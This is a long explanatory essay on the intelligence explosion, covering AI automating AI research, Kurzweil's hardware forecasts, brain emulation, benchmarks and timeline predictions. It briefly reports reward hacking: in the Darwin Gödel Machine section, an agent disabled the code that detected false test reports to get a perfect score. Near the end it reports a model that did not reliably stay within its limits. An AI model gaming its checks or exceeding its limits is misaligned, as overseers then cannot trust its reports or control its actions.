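MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expected about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers", even without a software feedback loop. Their argument avoids the dispute over recursive self-improvement but requires broader AI, because progress across technology depends on chemists and engineers as well as AI researchers. Eth and Davidson's argument requires less breadth at the start but depends entirely on the feedback loop.

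### The last tenth

Critics can accept all this and still argue that AI research itself requires nearly the whole range of human abilities. A researcher has to choose a question worth months of work, guess why a training run failed, and notice when a result is too good because the test answers were in the training data. She also has to remember what she has already tried and persuade colleagues to give up computing time for her idea. A system that could do all of this without people might be so close to human-level AI that the distinction would hardly matter. Chalmers allowed that the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence, and thought that an explosion involving more limited systems would be correspondingly limited.

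Claims that a task requires general intelligence have a poor record. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. The claim is harder to dismiss for AI research, which combines very different tasks, because it would hold if even one of them could not be automated without general intelligence.

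As with other bottlenecks, that task then limits the whole project, which goes only ten times faster if machines do nine-tenths of the work instantly. In AI research, the last tenth might be deciding what to try and what the results mean. In general, if a share f of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f):

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Overall speed-up |
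|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

To get from a tenfold speed-up to a hundredfold one, machines have to take over nine-tenths of the remaining work, which consists of the tasks that were hardest to automate. A narrow system can therefore start an acceleration, but the acceleration will stall unless machines keep becoming able to do a wider range of tasks, at least within AI research.

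The formula assumes that people will keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. When each photograph cost money and took an hour to develop, photographers thought carefully before pressing the shutter. With digital cameras, many take hundreds of pictures and pick the best. If programming takes almost no effort, AI researchers might likewise try a hundred mediocre ideas instead of spending a week choosing one. They would then spend less time on judgement, although someone would still have to pick the best result, and each attempt would use computing power.

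A tenfold speed-up matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, but a single jump to a faster pace isn't an intelligence explosion. The critics' argument explains well why narrow AI might cause that jump, but not why it might cause an explosion.

### Two programs that improve AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a working example of a narrow loop. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models then suggest changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the basis for further suggestions. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

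Gemini helped speed up its own training before anyone had general human-level AI, but the feedback loop was weak. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and the easy savings would run out. Faster training also doesn't by itself make Gemini better at designing AI. People still did the last tenth of the work, choosing the problems and writing the scoring rules.

AlphaEvolve also gives some evidence about whether G brings H with it. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. The same method that optimised code could therefore also do some original mathematics. But one would expect the skill to spread to these problems, because a computer could score the answers to all of them.

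The Darwin Gödel Machine tests self-improvement more directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with trial and error:

1. They began with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software.
2. The agent examined its own failures and rewrote part of its own code.
3. They tested the new agent on programming tasks and, if it still worked, added it to an archive.
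4. They picked an agent from the archive to produce the next one, and repeated the process 80 times.

The best agent solved 50% of the problems on a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing between them.

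Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. This version made less progress, so agents that were better at programming seem to have been better at improving programming agents. This is a small piece of direct evidence for Chalmers's requirement that more G leads to the creation of more G.

The language model inside the agents never changed, however, so improving the software around it could bring only limited gains. A stronger loop would have to improve the model itself, which takes far more computing power. The scores weren't always reliable either. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the code that detected false reports. Eurisko's self-promoting rule had exploited its ratings in much the same way 40 years earlier.

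### How much AI research AI does

By 2026, AI companies were using their models throughout their research, and two of them published measurements. Both companies were reporting on their own products, so the measurements need independent checks.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. Leading is a much stricter standard than writing code. Anthropic had already reported, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May.

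If that 26% had taken 26% of the working time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The rise from under 1% in six months is more impressive than the 26% itself, but the remaining work may be harder to hand over to Claude.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, and said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. A system that needs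 help that often can still save researchers a lot of time, but it isn't close to running a research programme alone.

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so AI may no longer slow such developers down. But the trial is a good reason to prefer tests in which somebody other than the user judges the result.

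Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who could judge the quality of the work, rejected both of the resulting papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

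Two cases are too few to establish how often AI research succeeds. If the agents produced acceptable papers half the time, two independent attempts would still both fail one time in four. Newer models have come out since July. But as the critics predicted, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents could do the work that takes up much of a researcher's time without producing research that satisfied experts.

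Systems well short of general human-level AI already improve AI, which is evidence against the strongest form of the requirement. It doesn't show that they could keep doing so at an increasing rate without people. For that, they would need the range of abilities used in AI research, which is much narrower than everything people can do but broader than any system had publicly demonstrated by the autumn of 2026.

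## The predicted dates and what they rest on

People were predicting when machines would match or surpass us long before any machine could help with AI research. The best-known early predictions date different events and have different grounds:

| Who | Event | Date | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | His judgement that this was more likely than not |
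| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Steady improvement in computer hardware |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The Singularity | By 2021 | Computing speed, extrapolated |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | The price of computing, plus progress in brain science |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | The price of computing |

The dates Good and Yudkowsky predicted have both passed. Yudkowsky had given up his date, 2021, by 2010, when Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky had marked his article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed either the estimate or the argument from hardware.

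Vinge's window, which ends in 2030, is still open. He named calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Readers can eventually check a prediction that names a year, but not one whose deadline keeps moving. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) recalled friends asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule. He replied that he still considered it the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", and he kept the same dates.

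Kurzweil kept both of his dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that he and Vinge both generalised from Moore's law, but that Kurzweil distinguished the progress of a single technology from that of technology as a whole. A single technology speeds up and then levels off in an S shape. Another then takes over, and the "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. Bostrom was more cautious, making his prediction conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible at all.

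The cascade fits the history of computing quite well, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But it also makes Kurzweil's law hard to refute, because whenever one technology levels off, he can say that the next is on its way. The best test is whether the price of computing fell as fast as he predicted.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil reached 2045 by comparing the computing power of brains with the computing power that money would buy. In his 2005 book he estimated the brain's capacity by scaling up from small parts of it:

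- **Sight.** The image-processing layer of the retina contains about 0.02 grams of neurons. Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that it detects edges and motion 10 million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is 75,000 times heavier, so it needs about 10¹⁴.
- **Hearing.** Locating sounds as well as people do takes about 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. This also gives about 10¹⁴.
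- **The cerebellum.** A simulation of 10,000 neurons took 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 for each neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵.

The multiplication is correct in all three cases. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be conservative, and allowed up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's brain. But all three estimates depend on the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the part someone has studied, and nobody knows whether tissue used for long-term planning needs as much as tissue that detects edges.

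He then worked out when computers would catch up:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore provide 10²⁶ calculations a second.
4. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, also provide 10²⁶.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new computers will then provide 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains together.

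Kurzweil didn't think matching human brains in the early 2030s would be a profound enough change, so he set the Singularity at the fifth step.

The arithmetic is again correct, but the fifth step requires extremely fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. His forecast for 2005 to 2025, from 10⁹ to 10¹⁶, needed one every ten months. Elsewhere in the book, he expected $1,000 of computing to overtake all human brains by 2050, not by the mid-2040s.

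Twenty years later we can check the first part. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ ordinary (32-bit) calculations a second. So $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³, roughly 1/200 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2025. By Nvidia's figures, the card is much faster at the crude 4-bit arithmetic that some AI models can use. At that speed, $1,000 buys about a sixth of what he forecast.

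Using the 32-bit figure, computing per dollar doubled about every 15 months from 2005 to 2025. If that rate continues, a trillion dollars will buy 25 times the capacity of all human brains in 2045, instead of a billion times, and won't buy a billion times until the late 2070s. Using the 4-bit figure, it will do so around 2060. Kurzweil argued that mistakes about the brain hardly affected his date, since a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. With a doubling every 15 months, the same error would delay it by about 13 years.

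The weakest step, from computing power to intelligence, involves no arithmetic. Kurzweil counted calculations per second and then described the result as *intelligence* a billion times more powerful than ours. A warehouse of computers running payroll software does an enormous number of calculations but has no general intelligence. Kurzweil did allow extra time for software in his earlier date. He expected $1,000 to buy the hardware for a brain around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, which is roughly how he got 2029. But he gave no similar estimate of how software would turn a billion times more computing into a billion times more intelligence by 2045.

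Kurzweil predicted that early in the 2010s a supercomputer would reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he estimated to be the capacity of a human brain. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011, but it was no more intelligent than other supercomputers. Kurzweil could reply that the software wasn't ready, but his critics were making the same argument.

### The missing software

Boden told Oxford University Press that hugely increased computing power and data storage would "certainly come", but added, "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware." Chalmers also regarded software as the main bottleneck, so he thought hardware trends were a poor guide to dates.

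Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the longest version of this argument in *Technology Review* in October 2011. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints parts of the exchange. Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law was only a description of past progress, and that such laws "will work until they don't". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, from a research project on the future of AI, breaks down the rest of their case:

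1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to happen by 2045.

Allen and Greaves supported the third step with the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs come at unpredictable times, with slow laboratory work in between. In extracts that appear in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves allow that a Singularity might happen one day, but expect it to be "a very long time coming".

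AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves hadn't given enough evidence for their prediction. Even if progress is slow, when a Singularity could happen also depends on how much progress is still needed. Allen and Greaves measured neither the speed of progress nor the amount remaining.

In his reply, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He had three main answers:

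- Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. Likewise, individual inventions are unpredictable but the overall trend is not.
- The trend towards smaller vacuum tubes did stop, but as it neared its end, researchers worked harder on a replacement.
- The brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit in the genome. Kurzweil put this at tens of millions of bytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. It must therefore repeat the same patterns many times.

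The comparison with gas is poor because physicists can explain why the random movements of trillions of particles average out, but nobody has a similar explanation of why engineers should keep finding improvements on schedule. The genome argument is better. It shows that the brain's inherited design is much smaller than its finished wiring. But a short answer can still be hard to find, just as someone who knows that a password has ten characters still doesn't know what it is.

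Both sides expected people to learn a lot about the brain first. Kurzweil wanted researchers to find out how its parts work and use the same methods in software, while Allen and Greaves thought that creating the software required "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Instead, companies built language models by training large neural networks on text, which is closer to the third route, building something from scratch. The programs that define these networks are short, and nearly all the information in a finished model comes from training. This fits Kurzweil's point that a small design can produce a complicated mind if it learns.

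His emphasis on hardware also looks better than it did in 2011, because training such models takes vast amounts of computing power. But Boden and Chalmers were right that hardware was not enough without new ideas, since running the K computer's old programs for longer would not have produced a language model.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined whether anyone is good at this kind of forecast. In 95 of the 257 AI predictions in their database, which went back to the 1950s, they could find a date for AI that performs about as well as people at cognitive tasks. They remarked that the main evidence for one of Kurzweil's laws was Kurzweil's own expertise.

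The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, but people made it in different decades, so they weren't agreeing on a date. One possible reason for the range is that 20 years is near enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check soon. Someone who always predicts AI in 20 years will eventually be right, but their predictions don't help us estimate when it will arrive.

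Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction *relied* on expert authority. Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures from a version of the same data:

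| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People working on human-level AI were the most optimistic. This may reflect what they knew, or it may be that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it.

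Forecasters may also choose dates they will live to see. Kevin Kelly called this tendency the Maes–Garreau law. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Pattie Maes compared predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers with the years the predictors would turn 70. According to Rodney Brooks, the dates matched, but nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala found no sign, in the AI predictions they studied, that people expect AI to arrive shortly before their own death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested this another way, by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI shortly before their own death, a 30-year-old would typically say about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

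AI Impacts added that the law might still hold for predictions of uploading and the Singularity, because these could save people from dying, while human-level AI alone might not. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would turn 97 in 2045, is an obvious candidate. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces his interest in future technology to the early death of his father, whom he hopes to bring back. That gives him a reason to want an early date, but the slower fall in computing prices is a much better reason to doubt 2045.

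### Copying a brain

Boden's claim that we were "nowhere near simulating general human intelligence" is ten years old and needs rechecking. "Simulating" could mean copying how a human brain works or matching what people can do by some other method.

Copying a brain requires a map of its neurons and connections, recordings of how they behave, and a program that reproduces the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, divides the work similarly. The maps have improved most. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times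 that volume.

Turning a map into a working brain is harder, because a wiring diagram doesn't fully show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns. A 2024 simulation, based on the fly map, correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, but it couldn't learn, and its neurons were much more alike than real ones. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers reported simulating a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation combined data from many mice and doesn't reproduce a mouse's behavior.

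Boden is still right if "simulating" means copying. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to help produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, but it didn't. Chalmers allowed until about the end of the century for good simulations of brain cells and their connections, so the slow progress doesn't count much against his prediction.

### Matching people by other means

AI systems have come much closer to people without copying them. Three tests show how fast this has happened, though each has serious limits.

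ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

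ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models because they all run in the same standard harness. The higher score suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the environments but lost track of what it had learned unless other software helped. People are also allowed notebooks, so it isn't obvious that such help is cheating. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was human-level AI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of the original 50. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two percentages come from different sets, so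 they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, although Epoch withheld some.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, is the closest of the three to ordinary work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software. A model with a 16-hour horizon also still fails half of the 16-hour tasks, which is more than most employers would accept from an engineer.

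In all three tests, somebody else chooses the problem and can tell whether the answer is right. Systems do worse when they have to judge their own work over a long project, as in the Kirgis experiment, where experts rejected both papers AI agents produced. They can also be unreliable in ways that a test of ability won't show. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. None of the three tests requires physical work in an unfamiliar place, such as cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen.

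### How Boden's argument stands

Boden's description of AI as many separate, narrow intelligences no longer fits the evidence. One model can now write programs, prove theorems, discuss law and explore an unfamiliar game. Several of the largest AI companies now say their goal is to build a single, integrated intelligence, which Boden said most researchers had given up on.

In 2018 she told the British Academy Review that she didn't think any AI system of the time could see why a goal David Beckham scored from his own half was special, and then find the language to describe it. She said that programs used canned phrases or statistics about which words go together, and understood nothing. Language models still learn from the statistics of text, but they write far better than the programs she had seen. Whether they understand what they write is a separate question, which Chalmers avoids by defining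 intelligence in terms of behaviour.

"Too expensive" also looks wrong, at least as a reason why nobody would try to build human-level AI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The money could run out before anyone succeeds, but companies are willing to spend far more than most people would have guessed in 2016.

Boden's claim that human-level AI requires a complete theory of human psychology is harder to judge. It has not been refuted, since no machine yet equals people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. But if the theory were necessary, one would expect progress to stall without it, and AI went from narrow programs to the systems of 2026 while psychology remained very incomplete. A defender of Boden has to explain which ability that machines still lack requires the theory, and why the abilities they have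 gained did not.

AI still doesn't meet her standard of a single, integrated intelligence, because that standard included motor control and learning. Robots are still clumsy at unfamiliar household jobs, and most models don't keep learning from their work as an employee does. So "not there yet" is accurate, but "nowhere near" is much too strong for short intellectual tasks with checkable answers. "Nowhere near" is more defensible for everything else, and Hassabis used the phrase about human-level AI as late as January 2026.

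Boden also thought that AI would probably never equal humans in practice. This could still prove true, but it looks considerably less likely than it did in 2016.

### What current forecasts date

Recent forecasts also disagree, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
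| AI Futures Project, around January 2026 | AI that writes software by itself | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, around January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Human-level AI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Human-level AI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, sets precise rules for each question. To count as weakly general AI, a system must do well at school mathematics, sentence puzzles and a form of Turing test, and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all of this and still be hopeless at most jobs. The later question has harder requirements, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a complicated model car.

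The Forecasting Research Institute set a far higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asking when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Its superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting other events. The panel's median chance of this happening before 2100 was 80%, and the dates in the table assume that it does. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of human-level AI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

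The AI Futures Project has changed its dates most often. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best programmers in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. The Guardian (2026) reported in January that the group had moved the first event to the early 2030s and the second to 2034. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which on its own suggests earlier dates.

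Small changes in that rate have a large effect on the predicted date. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. It gets there in mid-2028 if it doubles every four months, and at the end of 2029 if the doubling time returns to METR's long-run average of 196 days. Anyone who extrapolates METR's trend to human-level AI also assumes that success at longer software tasks will bring the other abilities with it, much as Kurzweil assumed that enough computing power would bring general intelligence. The assumption about METR's trend is more reasonable, because METR measures what systems can do and Kurzweil measured only the computing power they ran on.

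None of the dates for human-level AI is a date for the Singularity, and Kurzweil himself put 16 years between the two. If a machine meets the institute's standard in 2047, what follows will depend on the returns to research. An intelligence explosion might follow within a year or two if returns are high enough, but if they are low, superintelligence might take until the 2080s or never arrive.

The order could even be reversed if machines learn to do AI research before they can do every other kind of office work. An intelligence explosion could then be under way before AI can match a good divorce lawyer, and so before it meets the standard used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.
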